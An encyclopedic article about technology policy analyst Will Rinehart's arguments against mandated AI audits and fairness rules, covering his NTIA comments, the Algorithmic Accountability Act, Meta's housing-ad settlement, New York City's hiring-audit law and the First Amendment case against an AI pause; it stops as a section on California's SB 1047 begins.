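# Will Rinehart on AI regulation, at the Center for Growth and Opportunity and after

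## Who Rinehart is and what was being proposed in 2023

Will Rinehart is an American technology policy analyst and a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington. Before joining AEI, he was a senior research fellow at the Center for Growth and Opportunity (CGO), a research centre at Utah State University that favours market-based policy. He has argued for light regulation of artificial intelligence in both posts. He thinks lawmakers should show a real harm before they write a rule, and should look first at existing laws.

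In 2023, while at the CGO, Rinehart wrote to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises on technology policy, about AI fairness and audits. Later, at AEI, he wrote articles on state AI bills and the cost of complying with AI rules.

### From the American Action Forum to AEI

Rinehart studied political science at the University of Illinois and applied economics at Johns Hopkins, and he has worked mostly for policy groups that lean towards free markets. *William Rinehart*, his profile at the International Center for Law & Economics, has the fullest list of these jobs. He studied state budgets, energy and taxes at the Illinois Policy Institute, worked on advertising policy at the Progress & Freedom Foundation, ran operations at the International Center, and was a research fellow at TechFreedom. He then became director of technology and innovation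 policy at the American Action Forum, another Washington think tank.

At the American Action Forum, Rinehart wrote a primer on AI, with a policy agenda for Congress and the executive branch. In its press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, the think tank drew three points from the primer: premature regulation would probably hurt innovation; large firms had taken the lead in using AI and "shouldn't be punished for doing so"; and the United States should use many strategies rather than one, with industries and individuals working alongside agencies.

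The release has no date, but Rinehart went from the forum to the CGO, so the primer came before his 2023 comments. It already contains much of his later position. By using the word "premature", Rinehart objected to the timing of AI regulation and left open that government should regulate AI at some point. That objection needs some account of when the right time would be, which he and a co-author gave in 2023. They borrowed a test from regulatory economics, under which government should act once it can identify a market failure and show that the remedy would improve on it.

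The Center for Growth and Opportunity announced his hiring in another undated notice. He was to manage its technology policy research from a new Washington office, covering telecommunications, the internet and data, "with a focus on emerging technologies and innovation". The notice did not mention AI separately. The month he started is uncertain, but he held the post by 6 March 2023, when he filed his first comment with NTIA.

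Rinehart left the CGO between January and 22 March 2024, unless his posts there and at AEI overlapped. In *Why Utah’s ‘Simple’ Social Media Reform Could Set a Dangerous Privacy Precedent*, an op-ed of 24 February 2025 about a Utah privacy bill, Rinehart (2025) wrote that he had worked at the Utah State group "until last year", meaning 2024. AEI was publishing his work by 22 March of that year. An AEI-era biography, *Will Rinehart*, does list AI regulation among his research areas, along with diagnostic testing, guidance from federal agencies and the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking.

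### The CGO

The CGO dates from 2017. According to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups and their funders, the Charles Koch Foundation and the Huntsman Foundation set it up with a joint donation to Utah State's business school, and it still takes money from organisations and individual donors. Its stated mission, in the State Policy Network's *The Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University*, is to study what raises opportunity and long-term growth "by unleashing innovation, entrepreneurship" and the like.

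The CGO's senior staff had similar backgrounds. Christopher Koopman, who was executive director when Rinehart arrived, had run the technology policy programme at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. Neil Chilson came from Stand Together, the philanthropic network that Charles Koch founded. The CGO therefore seems to have started with a presumption in favour of markets. That does not make its fellows' arguments good or bad, and the CGO attaches a notice to their work that the views are their own.

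Chilson was the one whom the Center for Growth and Opportunity (CGO) hired to study how different kinds of regulation help or suppress innovation, with a focus on antitrust and on technologies such as AI. He is a lawyer and computer scientist and had been chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. While at the CGO, he and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, wrote an op-ed titled *Overregulating AI Will Disrupt Markets and Discourage Competition*. It called for a "light-touch approach" and warned that heavy rules in the name of algorithmic fairness would hold back technologies that can save lives. Chilson has also since left the CGO, and a Federalist Society biography lists him as head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute.

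### His writing on AI, by date and affiliation

- Before the CGO, at the American Action Forum: the AI primer and policy agenda.
- 6 March 2023, CGO: Rinehart's *Public Interest Comment for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, which he wrote alone, on data practices, bias and fairness.
- 2023, after 25 April, CGO: Chilson and Rinehart's *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, on AI accountability. It has no date of its own, but the two men cite a joint statement by four federal agencies from 25 April as having come out "earlier this year".
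- Undated, CGO: a short comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the name willrinehart, on whether a pause in AI development would be legal.
- 19 March 2025, AEI: *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), on compliance costs.
- 9 September 2025, AEI: *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill* (2025), on AB 1018, a bill about automated decisions.
- 9 April 2026, AEI: *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), on whether competition between AI companies makes their models safer.

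Rinehart also writes a Substack newsletter, Exformation, where he introduced a site for tracking AI policy in 2026, as Reletter's *Exformation* records.

No article from his CGO years has surfaced on state AI bills, compliance costs, or the Algorithmic Accountability Act, the federal bill closest to what he was arguing against. He doesn't name that bill in either of his NTIA comments. His cost estimates and criticism of state legislation therefore belong to his time at AEI, not CGO.

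### Four terms and a hiring tool

Most of the 2023 argument depends on four terms, which one example can illustrate. Suppose a company receives 1,000 job applications, 500 from men and 500 from women. It uses software to score them and forward the best to a recruiter. The software forwards 100 men and 60 women. Nobody set it to consider sex, but it lowers scores for gaps in employment, which more of the women have.

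This is disparate impact, a worse outcome for one protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. The tool passes 20 percent of men and 12 percent of women. That difference alone does not show that the tool is unfair. Long gaps may predict trouble in this particular job, or perhaps the comparison should cover only applicants with similar experience. Rinehart wrote to NTIA about, among other things, how to choose between such comparisons.

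In an algorithmic audit, someone, often an outsider, examines the system against a stated standard. Here an auditor would calculate the two rates from the company's records and report the difference. New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of this kind for automated hiring tools since July 2023 (Goodwin, 2025), when federal policy was being debated.

An impact assessment is a company's own written account of a software tool's risks and benefits. The employer, or the firm that sold it the software, would describe what the tool is for, what data it uses and whom it might hurt. Some companies do this voluntarily, and the debate in 2023 was over whether the law should require it.

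Economists call it a market failure when a market falls short of an efficient outcome, in which nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Chilson and Rinehart give the usual four causes: effects on third parties, unequal information, public goods and market power. They consider the first two relevant to AI, and the hiring tool shows both. The software firm's customer is the employer, who may be happy with a product that saves a week of reading. The women it wrongly rejects are third parties who can't take their business elsewhere because they aren't customers. The employer may also have no idea how the tool produces its scores. Hiring is therefore a hard case for anyone who wants to rely on customers to keep AI companies honest, and legislators kept returning to it.

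### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

The most detailed federal proposal was the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced on 3 February 2022. It revised a 2019 bill, expanding it from 15 pages to about 50. *The US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 vs. The EU Artificial Intelligence* (Mökander, Juneja and colleagues, 2022) compared the bill with the European Union's AI Act, which was then still a draft.

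The bill applied to companies that used automated systems for critical decisions, meaning decisions with a significant legal or material effect on a consumer's life, such as access to education, a job or a loan. It covered only companies with more than $50 million in annual turnover, more than $250 million in equity value, or data on more than a million users.

Such a company would have to assess the system before using it, and afterwards assess the whole decision process that included it. It would also have to describe how it made the decision before and explain what the software was supposed to improve. Our employer, for example, would have to compare the software with the recruiters it replaced. Mökander and colleagues liked this requirement because human judges have prejudices too. Rinehart makes the same observation but draws a different policy conclusion from it.

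The company would also have to keep checking whether the system performed differently by race, sex, age, disability and several other traits, where it had that information. The bill left much of the rest to the FTC, including what companies would have to submit. The FTC would also host a public repository of these systems and get money for 75 more staff, according to *US lawmakers propose Algorithmic Accountability Act*, a news item from IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

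Mökander and colleagues thought the bill was pragmatic on the whole but found several gaps in it. It did not precisely define "performance", so a lender could approve the same share of applicants from every group, report that as equal performance, and still give some groups smaller loans. A company could also stop collecting data on race and so have nothing to analyse. Other researchers had already shown that an algorithm built to discriminate can pass a standard fairness audit. The bill's sponsors wanted both equal treatment and equal outcomes, which Mökander and colleagues called "a hardly achievable aspiration" because the common definitions of fairness are incompatible in all but trivial cases.

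That last point is very close to what Rinehart told NTIA seven months later, but here it comes from people who wanted a law. They thought the bill was too modest and regretted that it left out government agencies, which use such software to help decide, for example, which families child welfare officers should investigate. So the technical difficulty of measuring fairness does not by itself decide the political question, since one can accept that difficulty and still want companies to write down what they measured.

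The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023, and no version was before Congress when NTIA asked the public for comments in January and April. Its sponsors reintroduced it on 21 September 2023, the date on their press release at Vote Smart, *Booker, Wyden, Clarke Introduce Bicameral Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The new version covered systems that companies sell as well as those they use, and the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) describes the field as running from generative AI to "simple rules-based automation". House members later introduced another version, H.R. 5511, the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), which went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce.

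### The Blueprint and NTIA's two requests

The White House had meanwhile published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. The Blueprint, a statement of principles without legal force, called for safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, control over personal data, notice that a system is in use with an explanation of what it did, and a human to turn to when it goes wrong. It applied to automated systems that could meaningfully affect the public's "rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services". That definition easily covers the hiring tool, along with much software that few people would have called AI in 2022.

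NTIA, part of the Department of Commerce, made the first of its two requests on 18 January 2023, when it announced an inquiry into how companies' data practices may do outsized harm to marginalised or underserved communities (NTIA, 2023). The notice appeared in the Federal Register two days later. One of NTIA's concerns was that a platform may show a job advertisement mostly to men even when the employer has not aimed it at any particular group.

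Rinehart filed his comment on 6 March. He asked the agency to look for real harm before potential harm and to move cautiously, because a rule meant to help a disadvantaged group might leave it worse off. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, filed on the same day and asked for nearly the opposite. EPIC (2023) wanted transparency requirements for algorithms and mandatory risk and impact assessments, arguing that the "onus to avoid harms cannot rest on consumers". It called self-regulation an outdated model that had failed to prevent harm.

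The second request came on 13 April 2023, when NTIA asked how to build "a productive AI accountability ecosystem" through measures such as audits, impact assessments and certifications. It adopted the Blueprint's definition of automated systems and added one from the government's standards institute, NIST, that covers any machine-based system producing predictions, recommendations or decisions. Chilson and Rinehart objected that this covered nearly all significant software, which companies had sold and been accountable for over decades.

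They also pointed out that NTIA is not a regulator. It could write a report that might persuade Congress or another agency, but it could not order a company to audit anything. That lowered the immediate stakes, though a federal report in favour of mandatory audits would have been useful to the sponsors of a bill requiring something similar. In its seventh question, NTIA asked whether accountability mechanisms might "even frustrate the development of trustworthy AI". Chilson and Rinehart answered yes, if the government made them mandatory without first finding a market failure.

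## The 2023 case against mandated audits and fairness rules

In March 2023 Rinehart argued, mostly from statistics, that fairness in software is hard to measure and easy for laws to make worse. In June he and Chilson argued, mostly from economics, that markets and existing law already hold AI companies to account. These arguments fit together less well than Rinehart and Chilson assumed.

### What a company's data leave out

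Rinehart began his comment of 6 March by asking what process produced the data, a question he thought NTIA had skipped. A company records what it needs for its business. Walmart has scanner data because it sells groceries, and Facebook has a map of friendships because it runs a social network. Such data leave out whatever the business doesn't need, as well as many people with poor broadband or little experience of going online.

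Recorded data can also be wrong. Facebook sorted its users into "affinities" for advertisers. In a 2019 Pew survey that Rinehart cites, 13 percent of users called their categories very accurate, 46 percent somewhat accurate and 27 percent inaccurate, while 11 percent had no categories. He adds the last two figures and counts over a third of users as miscategorized. This overstates the errors, since Facebook had not categorized the 11 percent. His own case is a better example, because he is white and Facebook listed him under "African American multicultural affinity".

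He then turned to the word "bias", which to statisticians means the distance between an estimate and the true value. If the average height in a group is 5'10" and a model puts everyone at 6', its bias is two inches. Another model's four estimates, 5'8", 5'10", 6' and 6'2", average 5'11". Its bias is only one inch, but its estimates are spread out, which statisticians call variance. Model builders often accept more bias to reduce variance, or the reverse. The explanation is correct but has little to do with what NTIA was asking. A hiring tool can be free of statistical bias across all applicants and still pass far fewer women than men.

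His point about groups of different sizes is more useful. Training a model reduces its average error, and the larger group contributes most of that error, so the model fits the larger group better. The hiring tool, for example, might have learned mostly from men's records, in which a long gap often followed a dismissal. The gap means something else for a woman who spent three years raising children, but a model without information about sex can't learn the difference. A rule that forbids companies from using sex as an input could therefore hurt the women it is meant to protect.

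That is a good argument against one kind of fairness rule, but not against audits, because an auditor needs the same information. Chris Chambers Goodman concludes in *Algorithmic Bias and Accountability* that job applicants must disclose private data and let employers keep it before anyone can audit the outcomes.

### Calibrated scores and unequal errors

The March comment relies mostly on a conflict between definitions of fairness. Rinehart's example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica reported that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, and gave white defendants lower risk scores than their later conduct warranted. Later researchers found that the scores were calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score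 reoffended at about the same rate in each group.

Both findings can be true of the same scores. In a hypothetical example, software gives each defendant in two groups of 100 a score of either 0.8 or 0.2. In both groups, 80 percent of the people with the high score reoffend, as do 20 percent of those with the low score, so the scores are perfectly calibrated.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
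| Score of 0.8 | 50 people, 40 reoffend | 20 people, 16 reoffend |
| Score of 0.2 | 50 people, 10 reoffend | 80 people, 16 reoffend |
| All who reoffend | 50 | 32 |
| False positives (high score, no new crime) | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 68, or 6% |
| False negatives (low score, new crime) | 10 of 50, or 20% | 16 of 32, or 50% |

People who would not have reoffended are more than three times as likely to get a high score in group A as in group B. Among people who do reoffend, half get a low score in group B, compared with a fifth in group A.

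Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that this is unavoidable outside special cases. They compared average scores. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *x* the average score of those who do, and *y* the average score of those who don't. Calibrated scores add up to the number of people who reoffend, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*. In group A, *x* is 0.68 and *y* is 0.32; in group B they are 0.5 and about 0.24. If both groups had the same *x* and *y*, the equation would allow only one value of *p*, so the groups would have to reoffend at the same rate. The exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 1 and *y* is 0.

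Rinehart concluded that pursuing one kind of fairness is likely to come at the expense of another. The mathematics supports his case against any law that demands equality on every measure at once, but it doesn't make auditing futile. Somebody has to choose a measure, and the vendor of a calibrated score has already chosen calibration, whether or not the defendants know it. An auditor who published both error rates would at least let a judge see the effects of that choice.

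### Seventy-three teams and the judges of Kentucky

Rinehart also doubted that people who agree on a measure would arrive at the same number. He cited an experiment in which 73 research teams used the same survey data from several countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their answers ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones, and the teams' choices of statistical method explained very little of the spread. Other groups of analysts had similarly disagreed about red cards in football and about brain scans.

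But these teams were trying to answer an open question about cause and effect, and each built its own model to do it. An auditor under New York City's Local Law 144 has a much narrower job. *Pramana* (2026), a technical paper on checking the claims of AI agents, describes the city's audit as a test of whether selection rates differ between protected groups. The hiring tool passed 12 percent of women and 20 percent of men, so every auditor would get the same ratio, 0.6. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) turns the city's law into a longer list of criteria that also covers governance and risk assessment.

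This reply does not resolve all of Rinehart's worry. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave open whether an audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring process, and let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Honest auditors could easily disagree on these points. A fixed formula has problems too, as Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) showed in *Local Law 144* for tools that score each candidate. The city compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer who interviews only the top 5 percent could have equal shares of men and women above the median and still interview hardly any women.

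Rinehart again drew his practical evidence from the courts. The law professor Megan Stevenson studied Kentucky after it introduced risk scores to guide bail decisions. By Rinehart's account, she found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people before trial, and that the changes faded as they returned to their old habits. Elsewhere, a widely used score coincided with a sharp fall in pretrial detention in New Jersey and a rise in Lucas County, Ohio. Rinehart wanted NTIA to conclude that real outcomes matter more than potential harm. They do, but if the same score can have opposite effects in two places, somebody has to keep measuring those effects after a court or company starts using it. Stevenson herself asked for "careful and iterative evaluation".

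He was less careful about credit scores. He cited a study of Israeli loans in which introducing a credit score lowered borrowing costs for households with strong ties to one bank, apparently because that bank no longer had a monopoly on their credit history. He took this to suggest that scores had helped everyone, but the result he reports is about established bank customers, and NTIA had asked about underserved and marginalised communities.

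### Facebook's housing ads

Rinehart's main example of a remedy without a proven harm was Facebook. The National Fair Housing Alliance had alleged in a complaint that Facebook's tools let landlords restrict who saw their ads by sex, religion or national origin. The Justice Department brought its own case against Meta, Facebook's parent company, and settled it in June 2022. Rinehart told NTIA that "there was never a formal study or finding" that the tool discriminated in practice, and that advertisers might have used the labels to reach Black customers rather than to exclude them. He and Chilson repeated the argument in June.

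Research that Rinehart cites counts against his argument. Three pages earlier, he cites Muhammad Ali and colleagues, who found in 2019 that Facebook showed housing and job ads to audiences skewed by race and sex even when the advertiser chose neutral settings. He also cites Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues, who found biased results in the tool that Meta later dropped. Rinehart uses their study to show that the changes Meta made under pressure from the Justice Department had little effect. But the study couldn't show that the 2022 settlement had failed, because it first appeared in December 2019 and tested measures that followed an earlier settlement with the Alliance, as Imana, Shen and colleagues explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025).

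The Department of Housing and Urban Development had also investigated and concluded that Facebook's ad system broke the Fair Housing Act in three respects, according to the Justice Department. This was an agency's charge, and no court ruled on it because Meta settled. Rinehart would have been right to say that no court had found discrimination.

Rinehart also left out the larger part of the settlement. Besides dropping the tool, Meta had to build a new system for delivering housing ads, which an outside reviewer would check under court supervision. If the Justice Department judged the system inadequate, the case would go back to court. According to its later summary of the case, the department announced on 9 January 2023, two months before Rinehart filed, that it had agreed on numerical targets with Meta.

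Meta's system compares the audience an ad reaches with the audience eligible to see it. If men account for 50 percent of the eligible audience but only 40 percent of the ad's showings, the "variance" is 10 percent, the share of showings that would have to move from women to men. (Variance has a different meaning in Rinehart's height example.) The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to close the gap. Meta's target for race was to keep the variance at or below 10 percent for 81 percent of housing ads with at least 1,000 showings.

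Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying ads. They ran six ads in 36 pairs. The two copies in each pair were identical except that one carried the housing label, which switches the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the racial variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it, so the settlement had its intended effect.

Meta's system had drawbacks, as Rinehart had warned such remedies might. Across all the pairs, the ads reached about 10 percent fewer people, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose 12 percent. Some of the reduction in variance came from showing an ad less to both groups. But Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method, splitting the advertiser's budget between groups, and it reached more people at lower cost than Meta's system did. Much of the lost reach and added cost was therefore due to Meta's design,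 which the settlement allowed.

Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where no legal targets applied. The audience for one hair-product ad was 60 to 65 percent Black without the system, 55 to 60 percent with a job or credit label, and 43 to 44 percent with the housing label. The test was small, with one ad and three audiences, but it compared a voluntary measure directly with a mandatory one, and the voluntary one reduced the Black share of the audience much less.

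The settlement's targets were also poorly chosen, since they are based on how many times an ad is shown rather than how many people see it. An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. This is a fair example of Goodhart's law, which Rinehart had cited and which warns that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. The outside reviewer, Guidehouse, verified that Meta met its targets for May to August 2024, but Guidehouse works from figures that Meta supplies.

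### Markets, and the tests for overriding them

In their comment, filed on 12 June 2023, Chilson and Rinehart argued that NTIA had ignored the main way society already holds software companies accountable. A dissatisfied customer can go to a rival, leave a bad review or refuse to pay the price, and a company that wants customers' trust can publish its methods or hire an auditor. They did not object to audits, impact assessments or certificates that companies adopt to satisfy customers, because companies can revise them as customers' demands change.

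Before the government requires any of these, they wanted it to meet four tests drawn from a 1993 executive order on regulation and the White House budget office's guidance. The government should identify an existing or likely market failure. It should show that its remedy would improve matters. They thought officials often assume this, but in one experiment, simpler privacy notices hardly changed what people understood or shared. The benefits should exceed the costs, including lost efficiency. And the remedy should not damage market discipline.

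Chilson and Rinehart saw four ways a mandate could do that damage. Fixed disclosure rules might stop companies from finding better ways to explain a product. Compliance costs might keep small rivals out, leaving customers with fewer alternatives. Staff might work to satisfy a checklist instead of the user, and established firms might shape the rules to suit themselves. All of this is plausible, but they offered no example of an AI mandate that had done any of it.

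The market argument depends on customers noticing a problem and caring about it. Facebook's customers were the advertisers, and when the case settled, ProPublica reported that some were surprised to learn they couldn't reach a diverse audience even if they tried. Chilson and Rinehart anticipated this objection, arguing that such gaps attract entrepreneurs and pointing to new firms that sell AI certificates. But those firms sell to developers and employers, and Chilson and Rinehart conceded that companies may get too little feedback about harm to third parties.

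Chilson and Rinehart's first test is also hard to pass when the company holds the evidence. Goodman, the Pepperdine professor, discusses a warning by the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa that hiring software can discard applicants without keeping a record, and that trade secrecy can keep outsiders from examining the software. A duty to keep records would help the government find out whether there is a market failure, but the tests would require the government to show a likely failure before imposing that duty.

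Their argument about existing law was stronger. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans employment discrimination whether or not software is involved. If the AI in a driverless car causes a crash, injured people can sue the manufacturer under product liability law. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers or do them substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid. The Meta case supports this argument very well, since the Justice Department used an ordinary housing law to make one of the world's largest companies redesign an algorithm. But the two men cited it as a warning about well-meant changes that achieve little.

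Chilson and Rinehart made an exception for government. Because agencies have no customers to lose, the two thought accountability mechanisms were critical there to help the public, legislators and inspectors find abuses. This undercuts Rinehart's March comment, because his two best examples of how hard it is to judge an algorithm, COMPAS and Kentucky's bail scores, are tools of government, the sector where he wanted more oversight in June.

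Government has been slow to supply it. New York's state comptroller found in 2025 that the state had no effective AI governance framework for its agencies, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The comptroller's later audit of New York City examined the city's reliance on its agencies to report their own AI tools.

### What NTIA recommended

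In March 2024, NTIA published Ellen Goodman's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (2024), which drew eight recommendations from more than 1,400 comments. In most of them, NTIA asked federal agencies for guidance, research, staff and testing facilities. In the sixth, it went against Chilson and Rinehart's position by recommending that agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems "as needed" and seek new legal powers where they lacked them. Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024) quotes NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, comparing such audits to the financial audits of public companies.

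An NTIA employee read every comment, but the report's executive summary does not mention the CGO or address its argument, and none of the eight recommendations requires a demonstrated market failure before acting. The two sides overlapped in some ways. NTIA counted market pressure, along with regulation and liability, as a way to hold companies accountable, and thought better information would let companies compete on safety. It limited compulsory evaluation to systems with a high risk of harming people's rights or safety. But Chilson and Rinehart expected mandates to weaken competition, while NTIA thought buyers needed the information before competition could work.

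### Audit mandates in practice

New York City's hiring law is the longest-running test of a compulsory AI audit in the United States, and the results are poor. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only 19 audits appeared in the law's first six months. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025 and criticised how the city handled complaints and checked compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

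Rinehart could fairly say that this mandate has been close to the placebo he and Chilson described. It is weaker evidence about the four kinds of damage they feared, because a rule that companies can ignore is unlikely to drive out small firms or distract anyone from their customers. It also doesn't show what properly enforced audits would do for applicants. The audit firm Eticas, which sells software for complying with the law, found problems in the audits themselves. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists the reliability of the data and the range of groups covered among the things other cities should improve.

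Dean Ball makes a related complaint in *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, where he calls such assessments "perhaps the worst possible way to regulate AI". He compares them to environmental impact statements, which he thinks treat every construction project as guilty until the builder proves otherwise. Like Rinehart, he wants to compare software with the human decisions it replaces. That is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out assessments, since the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have made companies describe how they previously made those decisions.

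Ball's better point is about general-purpose models. A bank that trains a model to screen loan applications has only one use to assess, but a small business may use a chatbot to answer enquiries, draft proposals and send invoices. Under some bills, each of those uses could need its own assessment. Such bills usually make the business responsible for the assessments, though it knows much less about the model than the developer does. Ball thought a Connecticut bill could have applied to plumbers and electricians.

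Illinois has since put the duty on the developers. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, will require developers of the most advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries from 1 January 2028, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes. The revenue threshold addresses much of Chilson and Rinehart's concern about small rivals, but it doesn't settle who pays the auditor. Miles Brundage, who runs a research institute for AI auditing, has suggested that companies should pay for their audits but not choose the auditor. Meta, by contrast, proposed and paid its own reviewer, with the Justice Department's consent.

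## The argument against an AI pause and California's SB 1047, 2023 to 2024

While Rinehart was writing to NTIA about audits, others were proposing to stop advanced AI development altogether. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That September, West (2023), in *Debate series*, invited eleven people to debate an AI pause on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where many people who worry about AI risk write.

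On 6 October, Rinehart, then at the CGO, registered an account to comment. He called the posts "incredibly high quality" but "legally naive", because none of them mentioned the First Amendment or *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a case about encryption software. West encouraged him to write his own post, and on 16 October he replied that he was working on one.

Rinehart was at AEI by the time *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?* (2024) came out on 22 March 2024. *Congressional Digest* reprinted an excerpt in its May issue, *Pros and Cons of Regulating AI* (2024).

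### Software as speech

Rinehart starts from the claim that lower courts have treated software as a kind of speech. Developers train an AI model by writing software and running it on data. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution had written that there is a "good (though untested) argument" for a First Amendment right to train a large model on lawfully obtained data. If that right exists, a law against training would restrict speech, and the government would have to justify it in court.

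He also doubted that the president could order a pause. The Biden administration had used the Defense Production Act to make developers share safety test results, but Rinehart found no clear power in the act to stop a company's own project. Emergency powers were also limited, especially by the Berman Amendments, which protect informational materials from some presidential sanctions. He thought Congress would probably have to pass a new law.

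These claims are cautious and apply only to governments. The letter called for the labs to pause voluntarily, with a government moratorium only if they refused, and the First Amendment doesn't stop a company from pausing. Geoffrey Miller, who commented in the forum thread two weeks before Rinehart, thought the campaign might work mainly by stigmatizing reckless development. But according to *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, the invited debaters broadly agreed that governments would ban models above some limit on computing power. Rinehart was right that such a ban needs a legal basis and that the debaters had neglected it.

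### What Bernstein and Junger decided

Rinehart called *Bernstein* the benchmark. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and needed a licence to publish it because federal export rules treated such programs as weapons. According to Rinehart, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, recognised code as speech and struck down the law.

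A divided panel of three judges ruled for Bernstein in May 1999. The following month the government asked for a rehearing, as the Department of Justice announced in *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999). On 30 September the full Ninth Circuit granted the request and withdrew the panel's opinion in a two-sentence order, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). The rehearing never took place, because the government changed its rules and the court sent the case back. In 2003 the trial judge ruled for the government, finding that Bernstein lacked standing (the right to bring the suit), according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

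A withdrawn opinion doesn't bind any court. Rinehart doesn't mention the withdrawal in his pause article or in the piece on California where he repeats the passage. The same trial judge had held in 1996 that source code is speech. Lawyers can still cite that ruling, but other judges don't have to follow it.

His second case is sounder. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Rinehart quotes only that sentence, but the court went on to say that what the code does matters when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The judges didn't decide whether it did in this case, and sent the case back for the trial court to consider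 under the new export rules.

The Sixth Circuit also stated a requirement that would have helped Rinehart more than the sentence he chose. A government that restricts speech must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will reduce them directly and materially. Rinehart has asked for much the same thing in policy throughout his career. If a court accepted that training a model is speech, the government would have to produce evidence of danger, which would have been difficult in 2024.

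It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat First Amendment protection for AI development as an open question. They think it probably covers training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. People don't read weights to learn each other's ideas. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a machine executes. The *Bernstein* panel declined to protect object code, in an opinion the court later withdrew.

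They expect courts to uphold a licensing system for releasing models if it has proper procedures. A law that classified AI research as secret would be less likely to be upheld, since the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They agree with Rinehart that Congress would have to act first. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which takes the risk of AI catastrophe very seriously, so he has reason to hope that restrictions are lawful. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the institute presents the paper as a starting point and credits most of the work to Mark, a fellow from another organisation.

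Rinehart's argument faces a further difficulty, because Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish code and the export rules stopped them. A cap on computing power would leave everyone free to publish, teach and criticise any training algorithm, and would forbid only running it on an enormous number of chips. A court could still find that the cap restricts speech, perhaps by treating the finished model as an expressive product, but neither case settles that question.

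Lawyers also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects what AI models produce. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that AI companies make protected editorial choices when they select training data and set guardrails. He wrote the paper for TechFreedom, where Rinehart was once a research fellow. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that when a chatbot produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. He was concerned with safety laws, which he thinks can't work unless they limit what AI systems can "say".

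### SB 1047 in May and September 2024

Rinehart first criticised SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the safety of the largest AI models, in *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California* (2024), the 9 May issue of the newsletter he wrote for The Dispatch.

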